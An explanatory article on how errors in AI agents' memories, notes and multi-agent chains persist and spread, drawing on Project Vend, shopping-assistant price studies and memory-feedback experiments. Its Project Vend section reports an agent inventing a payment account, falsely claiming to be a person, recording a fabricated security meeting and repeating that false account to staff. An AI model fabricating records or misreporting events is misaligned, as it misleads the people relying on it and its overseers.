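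The same thing can happen with orders. An assistant that overestimates demand might buy 200 adapters, then later treat the purchase history as evidence that adapters sell well. To break the loop, an auditor has to find out who last changed the value and compare it with something the agent cannot edit, such as a supplier's invoice or the number of adapters that customers bought.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that benefited from correct tool results could do worse with persistently misleading results than with none. The researchers planted the misleading results, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents mislead themselves in this way.

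### Project Vend

The best-documented case of an AI agent running a real shop comes from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email its supplier, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

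Claudius lost money. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had invented. When staff became enthusiastic about metal cubes, it quoted prices without researching them and sold the cubes at a loss. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

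On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had explained that someone modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff.

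These failures had different causes, though Anthropic's account does not always settle which:

| Incident | Likely type of error |
|---|---|
| Invented payment account | Hallucination of a detail that belonged in a stored record |
| Cubes priced without research | Skipped tool call, and poor judgement in quoting anyway |
| Discounts resumed within days | Possibly memory, possibly eagerness to please customers |
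| Invented meeting in its notes | False write to memory, which it then repeated |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online | Poor judgement |
| Sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out | Poor judgement |

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers phase two, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius received software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and a web browser for checking prices. Its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product.

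The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers the mandatory checks among the most effective changes. A second agent, which acted as Claudius's manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

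Claudius still showed poor judgement after it was given better tools. It and its manager were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, until a member of staff told them that a US law of 1958 prohibits such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

Project Vend can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and procedures over the same period and didn't keep a comparison shop running under the old arrangement. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

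### Wrong prices from shopping assistants

Several studies in 2026 measured prices quoted by general-purpose assistants. The most widely reported came from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and collected 8,794 responses. It found a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction about an easily checked detail, for 86% of the questions.

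*Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) presents the share of questions counted as conflicts as if it were an error rate. Each question had about 40 answers, and a question could count as a conflict even if most of them were right. The figure for prices is more useful. Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, about 15% did not match the current listed price. The median error among these was $300, in a study that included expensive goods such as laptops, televisions and mattresses.

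Product.ai compared answers with listings, so it could not tell whether an assistant had read an old page, looked up the wrong model or never searched. A study by BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, gives more detail about causes. The company chose 136 websites where it could find no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search switched on, what each brand cost. The assistants still gave a price in 78.5% of responses, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026).

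Those prices were not necessarily wrong, since an assistant might have found a correct one on a review site. BeSeenByAI checked by hand all 38 cases that it had flagged because the assistants gave different numbers:

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
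| Effectively the same price | 4 |
| Error in the study's own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 cases clearly involved a wrong price or the wrong company. The 17 cases involving different plans or billing periods could still mislead a customer who did not notice which plan the price covered.

Accuracy also depends on the type of question. CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* tested a model with web search on 110 software products. The model's answers matched CostBench's records for 81% of monthly prices but only 34% of total costs for a team of 25. Some mismatches came from mistakes in CostBench's own records, so these figures don't measure the model's accuracy exactly.

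All of these assistants search the open web, so their error rates don't predict how often a shop's own assistant, connected to the shop's price database, will be wrong. Bad purchases can also have causes other than a wrong price. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 test runs. PPC Land describes a study by the search-tracking company Productrise, which found that identical products cost 21.6% more on average in Google's AI Mode than in its ordinary search results on the same day. A higher price from a different seller can be accurate, but a consistent preference for expensive offers would be a bias.

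## Following an error through later steps, other agents and other tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds reliable, but the chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find how many steps, *H*, an agent can take before the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level *s*:

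*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the accuracy per step. If a 50% chance of success is acceptable, a task can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy and 693 steps long at 99.9%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a single mistake ruins the task, but neither is quite true of real agents. An assistant that misreads a delivery date may notice its mistake when it sees the date again. If an agent caught and repaired half its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly would rise from 37% to about 61%. But a mistake that stays in the context can make further mistakes more likely.

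### How earlier errors affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested this second effect with a simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word and asked the model to keep a running total of the paired numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns.

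Long conversations can reduce accuracy even without earlier errors, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were affected no less than smaller ones. One likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

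This effect starts only after the first error, so it cannot change the share of runs with no errors, 37%, but it makes the other runs worse on average. Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% until its first error and 5% afterwards. Runs of 100 steps would then average about 2.5 errors instead of one.

Models that reason before they answer did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the result. In a related test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would amount to about one error in 9,750 steps. Real tasks are harder because an agent also has to decide what to do next.

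Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model adds the right number to a wrong total, so a model can make no new mistakes and still finish with a wrong answer. The shop's quotation for three adapters is wrong in this way, because it applies correct arithmetic to a wrong price.

### Rewritten notes keep the claim and lose the doubt

On long tasks, many agents replace their full history with a short record of the task, which the model rewrites after each step. The shop's assistant might begin with "adapter was €39 on 27 February, offer may have ended, check before quoting". After one rewrite this becomes "adapter €39, check price", and after another "adapter €39". Each version is shorter and sounds more certain. The model writes the third version from the second alone, so it can't recover the reason for the doubt.

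False claims can remain in an agent's notes after an update, even when new evidence contradicts them. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based simulation whose notes placed it in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The simulation then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next version of the notes had the correct room but still listed the substance in the pot.

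The simulation's output still showed an empty pot, but the claim stayed in the notes through several more rewrites. It then became vague and finally disappeared, and the notes were never updated to say that the pot was empty. The location had been corrected but became wrong again, although the agent had not moved. Choi and colleagues selected this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. They also point out that fewer false claims do not necessarily mean better notes, since a rewrite that discards most of the history removes true claims too.

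Warnings are among the things that rewriting loses. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, trained two kinds of agent to carry out tasks on simulated websites. One rewrote its notes at every step, while the other could only add to them. Sometimes an agent tried an action that the website software did not support and received an error message. The share of runs in which the rewritten notes still contained that message fell quickly:

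| Steps later | Runs that still had the error message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

The agent with rewritten notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only added notes. It repeated the action six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the other agent.

The agent that rewrote its notes also lost facts it had already found. One task was to name the reviewers who had praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. There were two, Rachel and T. Gannon, in different parts of the page. Both agents noted Rachel first. When the rewriting agent reached T. Gannon, it left Rachel out of its new notes and gave only one name in its answer.

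With the smaller of two models, the agent that only added to its notes had a modestly higher overall success rate than the agent that rewrote them, 36.9% against 32.8%. Better training examples raised the rewriting agent to 35.6%, which suggests that much of its weakness comes from training. Only adding to notes also has a drawback, because a wrong price stays in them just as a warning about it does.

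An agent probably benefits from a record of its mistakes only if the record marks them as mistakes. The error messages on the websites identified the action that had failed, whereas the wrong totals in the test by Sinha and colleagues looked just like right ones. This difference may explain why removing the history helped models without reasoning in that test.

### From a raw figure to an approved report

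When several agents work in sequence, an error can change form at each handoff. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a chain of four agents that produce financial reports. In its example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The third writes that the company faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply problems. The fourth approves the text because it has no source documents and can only check whether the report is internally consistent.

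In the shop, the wrong price of €39 might lead to a total of €117 and then to an email telling the customer that the order falls just short of free delivery. A manager who checks the email for wrong prices would miss the error because the email contains no prices.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output, across 140 questions about company accounts. They asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims without giving it the sources. It flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of that drop may be harmless, because agents also leave out figures when they condense the text. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report.

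They then added a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was ordinary code that compared the numbers in the text with known correct values and told the next agent about any mismatch. The errors that a check failed to flag give what the paper calls an escape probability. The last column below is a rough recalculation from the paper's other figures:

| Handoff | Published escape probability | Planted errors still in the text | Escape probability among those errors |
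|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figure to calculation | 24.6% | 96.8% | about 22% |
| Calculation to prose | 48.3% | 70.2% | about 26% |
| Prose to approval | 89.3% | 24.6% | about 57% |

The recalculation matters because the published probabilities appear to use all 346 errors at every handoff. By the third handoff, about three-quarters of the errors were already gone, but the 89.3% figure includes them as escapes. Errors get harder to catch once they are in prose, but by less than the published figures suggest.

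Singh and Pawar multiply the three probabilities to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but the measured share was 16.2%. Multiplying is valid only if the checks miss errors independently. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised that only to 76.9%. Errors that passed the first check almost always passed the others, which used the same method and reference values.

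When the only check came at the end, 58.4% of the errors remained in the report, barely fewer than with no check. This comparison is less fair than it looks because no agent remained to correct the errors that the final check flagged.

### When errors shrink along the chain

Later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes, in 500 runs. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported or false content. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

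They also followed individual claims from one model to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The improvement had a cost. Factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because models removed correct details along with false ones.

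The published averages also imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and Llama-3-70B always went last, so part of the fall may reflect the difference between the two models. A separate test with six different orders suggests that the chain also contributes to the fall. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first.

Errors shrank in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains because every model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were ones that models learn about in training. A later model could recognise a false statement about photosynthesis, for example. Many errors survived in the financial reports because each agent received only the previous agent's text, which did not reveal the true figure. A shop's price is more like the financial figure. If the chat assistant passes "€39" to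 the email assistant, the email assistant has no knowledge of its own to correct it.

### Lessons that spread to other tasks

Some agents turn their experience into general lessons, which can spread an error to other tasks. Suppose the shop's assistant quotes stored prices throughout February and nobody complains. It might save the lesson "stored prices are reliable, no need to call the price tool". In March, it would then quote stored prices for cables and chargers as well as adapters, without checking them.

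*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a lesson can also keep affecting an agent after it is deleted. The lesson influences what the agent does, and the agent stores a record of its actions and later draws new lessons from that record. If the shop deletes the lesson about stored prices, the assistant's memory still holds dozens of conversations in which it never called the price tool, and it may well draw the same conclusion from them again. Whether wrong lessons multiply depends on how many new ones each produces.

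The researchers tested agents on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went, and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. One version worked out guidance for each task from its stored records and threw the guidance away afterwards. Another kept the guidance for reuse. These were the success rates on new tasks:

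| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance hurt performance in all four cases, and badly for Llama. This does not show that false lessons were responsible, since even a sound lesson may distract an agent from its current task. In a further test on the shopping tasks, the researchers permanently added lessons vetted by GPT-5.5 to the agent that otherwise discarded its guidance, and its success rate still fell from 56% to 44%.

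Wang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by tracing each new lesson to the records it came from, then to the earlier lessons that were in the agent's context when it produced those records (the new lesson's ancestors). They flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the ancestor and its descendant look harmful. The paper also doesn't give the number of lessons in each group. For both reasons, I'd treat the loop as plausible but unproven.

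Another test compared correct and incorrect lessons on the same 30 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of them with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct lessons therefore added about five successes, while incorrect ones removed about one. An agent that stored no lessons would avoid that small loss but miss the larger gain.

### True records that suggest a false rule

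An agent can make a mistake even if every record it retrieves is true. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves six past orders with free delivery, and all six happen to include an adapter. It may then offer free delivery to a customer who wants a single adapter, although the real rule depends on the order total. Checking each record against its source would not reveal the error.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) created this kind of false association on purpose in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. They gave a small Llama model sets of six film reviews with correct labels and added the tag "[!]" to every positive one. They then put the tag on negative reviews and removed it from positive ones. A model that had learned the association should follow the tag instead of judging the review itself. They also ran the reverse version, and built 40 sets of reviews in all.

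The model's confidence in its answers was little help in finding the mistakes. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty case above a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the tag appeared on reviews of the opposite kind, confidence scored 0.499. The researchers' method, which reads the model's internal activations before it answers, scored 0.922. When they removed the tag, confidence scored 0.681 and their method scored 0.966.

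Few shops could use that method, because it needs access to the model's internals, but the design of the experiment is easy to copy. A single answer, however confident, would not reveal the association, so an auditor can ask for two quotations with the same total, one with an adapter and one without, and see whether the delivery charge differs.

Tran and colleagues also found that retrieving more examples led to more errors when the examples supported a wrong association. In their maths test, the stored problems linked a word such as "younger" with addition, but the new problem required subtraction. The model added more often as it was given more of these stored problems. Extra records help only if they include cases that break the pattern, such as an adapter order that did not qualify for free delivery.

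### Three assistants, one record

If the chat, email and quotation assistants all tell a customer €39, the customer needs to know where each answer came from to judge how strongly their agreement suggests that the figure is right.

Suppose the price is either €39 or €49, with equal chances beforehand, and any one source is right nine times in ten. If *k* independent sources all give €39, the odds that €39 is correct are

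odds = (0.9 / 0.1)ᵏ

With three independent sources, the odds are 729 to 1. The shop's assistants all read the same record, so *k* is 1 and the odds are 9 to 1, however many assistants the customer asks. The three answers have an effective sample size of one. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one of them misread the record, but it isn't evidence that the record is still true. After 1 March, even 9 to 1 is far too high, because the offer has ended.

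Agreement over time can mislead in the same way. If the assistant's notes list €39 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but it wrote each day's notes from the previous day's, the three entries are one observation copied twice. Choi and colleagues make the general point that a claim can recur in rewritten notes because the agent reused it, without any new support.

The customer needs a second piece of evidence that doesn't come from the record, such as the current price on the shop's own list, provided no assistant has edited the list to match its memory. An auditor can test whether the assistants depend on the same record by changing the adapter's price to €41 in a test copy of the memory store. If all three then quote €41, their answers should count as one piece of evidence.

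## Estimating whether a stored error becomes more or less common

So far, the shop's chat, email and quotation assistants have only read the record that gives the adapter's price as €39. Suppose they also save every price they quote. Each wrong quotation then adds another wrong record for later searches to find, and one error could become fifty. But if the memory store also contains the right price, the assistants may quote the right one more often, and the error would become a shrinking share of the records. Which happens depends largely on how an agent answers when the records it retrieves disagree.

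### The expected change from one write

Consider all the stored records about a single fact, such as the adapter's price. For each question, the software retrieves some of them, the agent answers from what it has read, and the answer becomes a new record. Four quantities describe this loop:

- *f*, the false share, is the proportion of records that state the wrong price.
- *n* is the number of records, including the one the agent has just added.
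- *k* is the number of records the software retrieves for each question.
- γ, the copy function, is the probability that the agent gives the wrong price, which depends on how many of the *k* records state it.

The number of wrong records among the *k* varies by chance. Averaging γ over the possible numbers gives γ_eff(*f*), the probability that the next write is false when the false share is *f*.

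Before the write, the store has *n* − 1 records, of which (*n* − 1)*f* are false. The write adds γ_eff(*f*) false records on average, so the expected change in the false share is

[(*n* − 1)*f* + γ_eff(*f*)] / *n* − *f* = (γ_eff(*f*) − *f*) / *n*

An error therefore tends to spread if the agent is wrong more often than its records, and to fade if the agent is wrong less often. An agent that repeated a randomly chosen record would be wrong exactly as often as its records, so the share of wrong records would not tend to rise or fall. Each write changes the share less as the store grows, because *n* is in the denominator. The same arithmetic applies to a bias if *f* counts the records that lean one way.

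### An assistant that retrieves three records

Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves three records per question and usually follows the majority. Its copy function is 0 when none of the three is false, 0.1 when one is, 0.8 when two are and 1 when all three are. If each retrieval is an independent draw from the store, then

γ_eff(*f*) = 0.1 · 3*f*(1 − *f*)² + 0.8 · 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + 1 · *f*³

At *f* = 0.3, the three terms are 0.044, 0.151 and 0.027, which add up to a 0.222 chance of a false write. This is lower than 0.3, so the false share tends to fall. At *f* = 0.8, the chance is 0.829, so the share tends to rise.

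| False share | Chance that the next write is false | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 | Falls |
| 0.3 | 0.222 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 0.463 | Falls |
| 7/11 (about 0.636) | 0.636 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.829 | Rises |
| 0.9 | 0.926 | Rises |

At a balance point, γ_eff(*f*) = *f*. One solution is *f* = 0, since this assistant never gives the wrong price unless it has read that price. Dividing both sides by *f* and rearranging gives 1.1*f*² − 1.8*f* + 0.7 = 0, whose solutions are 7/11 and 1.

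The expected change in the share of wrong records is small compared with the effect of chance. If 3 of 10 stored prices are wrong, the expected share after the next write is 29.3%, barely below 30%, but the actual share will be either 27% or 36%. If 7 of 11 records are wrong, the expected change is zero, but the next write will move the share from 64% to either 58% or 67%. After that move, the expected change is further in the same direction.

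Probability theorists know this loop as an urn problem. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes a 1980 model by Hill, Lane and Sudderth in which each step adds one ball to an urn, and the chance that it is red depends on the share of red balls already there. According to *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008), the share always settles at a stable balance point and has some chance of settling at each one. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) gives a test of stability: if the chance of adding a red ball is plotted against the share of red balls, the slope at that point must be no more than 1.

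In the shop example, the slope of γ_eff is 0.3 at *f* = 0, about 1.25 at *f* = 7/11 and 0.6 at *f* = 1. The store will therefore end up with either almost no wrong prices or almost only wrong prices. Two shops with identical assistants and identical starting records could end up at opposite extremes.

### 150 answers about an invented company

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with real language models in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They made up facts that no model could know, such as a revenue figure of 68.91 million for an imaginary company, then changed one digit in each to create a false version. In the main test, the store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the software retrieved eight records at random, asked the model a question without warning it about errors, and added the answer to the store. It never removed a record.

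The 15 runs covered five open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, with three invented facts per model. In eight runs, at most 31% of the stored records were false at the end. In the other seven, more than half were false, and in six of those, at least 94% were. The highest possible share was 159 out of 160, because one true record was permanent.

A rerun with 44 new facts per model gave the same two groups in different proportions:

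| | At most 31% false | In between | At least 51% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 runs | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 220 further runs | 39 | 8 | 173 |

The average final share in the 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure. The median was 98%, and 150 runs ended within ten points of it. A shop that tested its assistant this way and reported only the average would be describing an outcome that rarely occurred.

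Two runs with Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although seven of the first eight retrieved records were false in both. In one run, Gemma gave the right figure anyway and went on to give it in 148 of 150 answers, leaving the store 7% false. In the other, it repeated the false figure 146 times and gave some other wrong figure four times, and the store reached the maximum of 99.4% false.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, the share had already moved towards its final result by step 2, and waiting until step 30 did not make predictions more accurate. Chen and colleagues cannot fully explain this. The share changes more easily when the store is small, but they calculated that a run could still reach either extreme until step 49.

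Starting with fewer false records didn't reliably prevent runs from ending with mostly false ones. With Gemma, this happened in half of the runs that began with one false record in ten, 70% of those that began with three, 75% with five and 68% with nine.

### What the copy function predicts

To measure the copy function, Chen and colleagues counted how often each model gave a false answer for each number of false records it had retrieved. These are the results for two of the models in the 44-fact test:

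| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 10% | 71% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Gemma almost always gave the right answer if at least two of the eight records supported it, and almost never if only one did. Ministral's accuracy rose more gradually as more records supported the right answer.

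The researchers then replaced each model with a random rule that followed its measured curve, and simulated the same loop. The simulation matched the proportion of runs that ended mostly false to within about 5 percentage points on average. When they measured the curve on half the facts and used it to predict the other half, the predictions were off by 7 to 8 points on average. Predictions from a curve measured on only three facts were off by 28 points and made the stores look much safer than they were.

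The expected change predicted outcomes less well. Chen and colleagues treated the retrieved records as independent draws and calculated that a store with 90% false records should improve with four of the five models. But with those four models, 68% to 82% of the runs ended with mostly false records.

Part of this mismatch comes from the independent-draw formula. The software drew eight different records from a store of ten that contained one true record, so it retrieved seven or eight false ones every time. With the published curves, the exact chance of a false first write is between 89% and 94%. The false share should therefore rise at first with three of the models and fall very slightly with the other two.

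The same reasoning gives two thresholds for a random search that returns *k* distinct records. If exactly one of *N* records is false, the search finds it with probability *k*/*N*, and the next write is false with probability *k*γ(1)/*N*, where γ(1) is the copy rate when one of the *k* records is false. The current share of errors is 1/*N*, so the error tends to spread if γ(1) is above 1/*k*. When exactly one of the *N* records is true, the share of errors tends to rise further if γ(*k* − 1) is above 1 − 1/*k*. With eight retrieved records, the thresholds are 12.5% and 87.5%. Both assume that the agent always follows its records when they all agree.

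Gemma's curve implies that a store with one false record in ten should almost never become mostly false, but half the runs ended that way. The curve probably combines two kinds of fact. Runs that began 90% false reached the upper rows of the table only if Gemma was already correcting the store, so those rows mostly describe facts on which it resisted the false figure. On other facts, it may be far more likely to copy an error. The variation between runs supports this explanation. The random seed, which selected the fact and its false version, accounted for 58% of the variation in the final share, while the choice of model accounted for 6%. A single curve per model can therefore hide facts that are much more vulnerable to error than the rest.

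### Real facts and larger models

In a second test, Chen and colleagues used 36 real capitals from the public database Wikidata, with another real capital as the false answer. Two models went through 360 runs that began with one false record in ten. The researchers predicted that the false share would rise in runs where γ(1) was above 12.5% and fall in the others, and they were right in 353 runs.

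This is less impressive than it sounds, because the share nearly always fell. Only about 19 of the runs ended mostly false, so always predicting a fall would have been right about 340 times. Each prediction also used a γ(1) measured in the same run. The result supports the threshold as a description of the loop, but a shop couldn't have used it to forecast the direction on the first day.

Models repeat a stored error less often when they already know the correct answer. When all eight records were false, models repeated the error 100% of the time for invented facts, 71% for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Of the 360 runs that began with nine in ten capitals false, about 17% ended mostly false, compared with 76% of runs with invented facts for the same two models. A shop's current price is closer to an invented fact, because a model is unlikely to know it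 already.

The researchers expected more capable models to recover more often, and recorded a prediction that fewer than half of the runs would end mostly false. But all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 14 of GPT-4o's 20 runs ended mostly false. The measured copy function predicted Claude's result exactly, but it predicted 90% for GPT-4o when the observed rate was 70%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results show only that greater capability did not protect those two.

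### How the search changes the result

Random retrieval made the mathematics simple, but most memory software ranks records by their similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues repeated the loop with a similarity search on ten invented facts, after adding 90 unrelated records to each store. These are the proportions of runs that ended mostly false:

| Retrieval method | One false record in ten at the start | Nine false records in ten at the start |
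|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 93% |
| By similarity | 3% | 100% |
| By similarity, showing each value once | 90% | 83% |

The similarity search changed the results because it kept finding the same records. In one check, it returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, while random retrieval never did. The agent's new answers went into the store, but the search seldom retrieved them, so the feedback was much weaker and the store tended to stay on the side where it began.

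Similarity did not help distinguish true records from false ones, because the question contained the company's name but not the figure. A keyword search had the same weakness, scoring all the relevant records equally and returning the eight oldest. In a shop's records, those would include the prices most likely to have expired.

Showing each value only once, to stop a repeated error from dominating, also removes a true majority. In a store with nine true records and one false one, the agent has to choose between two values that look equally well supported. The search then filled most of the remaining places with unrelated records, which may have contributed to the poor result.

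### An agent that settled in between

A store that an agent writes itself does not always go to an extreme. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The agent stored every attempt with its own judgement of whether the attempt was correct, which it made without access to the right answers. For each new question, it retrieved the four most similar past cases and their judgements.

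The agent made errors on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved cases was a wrong one that it had judged correct, and on 61% when all of them were. It accepted 76% of its wrong answers as correct, along with 90% of its right ones. If *p* is the wrong share of the cases it trusts and *e*(*p*) is its error rate at that share, the balance point satisfies

*p* = 0.76*e*(*p*) / [0.76*e*(*p*) + 0.90(1 − *e*(*p*))]

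Asadolahi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the error rate, *e*(*p*) = 0.32 + 0.38*p*, and obtained a balance point of 45%. The observed share was 42%, and ignoring the feedback would have given 28%. The fitted line is too high at *p* = 1, where it gives an error rate of 70% instead of the measured 61%. A line through the two measured ends would give a balance point of about 39%, so the observed share lies between the two estimates.

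The share of wrong answers in this store settles between 0 and 1 because each question is new. The agent can answer wrongly even with good examples and correctly even with bad ones, so the share doesn't stay at 0 or 1. In the tests with invented facts, by contrast, the agent answered the same question every time and could copy a stored answer.

The agent might also tend to retrieve worse cases for harder questions, which would exaggerate the effect of memory. The relationship held separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions, so difficulty is less likely to explain all of it. The estimated gap in error rate between clean and fully wrong retrieval grew from 15 percentage points with one retrieved case to 33 with eight. The agent always read four cases, so the figures for other numbers of cases come from a reanalysis of its answers, not new runs.

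An agent that learns whether its answers worked may correct itself. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated software that favoured memories with a record of success when retrieving them. If an often-retrieved memory led to failures, its score fell and the software retrieved it less often. The shop's assistants receive no such signal, because a customer who is quoted €39 rarely has reason to object.

### Keeping every record or replacing old ones

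In an append-only store, correct records can become rare but never disappear, so an agent that usually answers wrongly can still sometimes answer correctly. Chen and colleagues showed this by building stores that were 90% false and asking four models each question eight times, retrieving records afresh each time. A single answer was right for 13% to 23% of the facts, depending on the model, but at least one of the eight answers was right for 63% to 75%.

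The weakness of such a store is that a search can miss a correction among the records already there. The truth never changed in these experiments, but the adapter's price rises from €39 to €49 on 1 March. Every stored "€39" then becomes false at once, so the false share jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing has been written to the store. If the store holds fifty such quotations and a tool call adds one record of €49, a random search for eight records will include the right price only 16% of the time. The search would have been more likely to include the correction while the store was small, and early corrections also worked best in one of the study's four interventions.

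A store that replaces records behaves differently. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, give each task four slots for past attempts, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure, and new attempts overwrite old ones. In their model, a slot is wrong if it holds an experience that looks useful but doesn't help. If a good slot goes wrong with probability *a* at each update and a wrong slot recovers with probability *b*, the flows in the two directions balance when the wrong share is

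*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 2% and *b* = 8%, for example, the wrong share settles at 20% wherever it starts. After 30 updates, a store that began 90% wrong would be about 23% wrong, and one that began 10% wrong would be just under 20%.

This assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant. If an agent fills one slot by copying from the others, *a* will rise as more slots contain errors, and the store may again have two possible outcomes. Overwriting can also destroy the last true record, which an append-only store always keeps. Yang and colleagues didn't measure either probability, because that would require establishing what each memory contributed to a result.

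In one test, 10% of an agent's initial memory consisted of planted useless entries. After ten rounds of training, such entries made up 0.15% of the memory, compared with 1.02% in a system that keeps adding records. The second system's share probably fell partly because new records diluted the old ones. The planted entries didn't come from the agent, so the test provides little evidence about errors that the agent copies.

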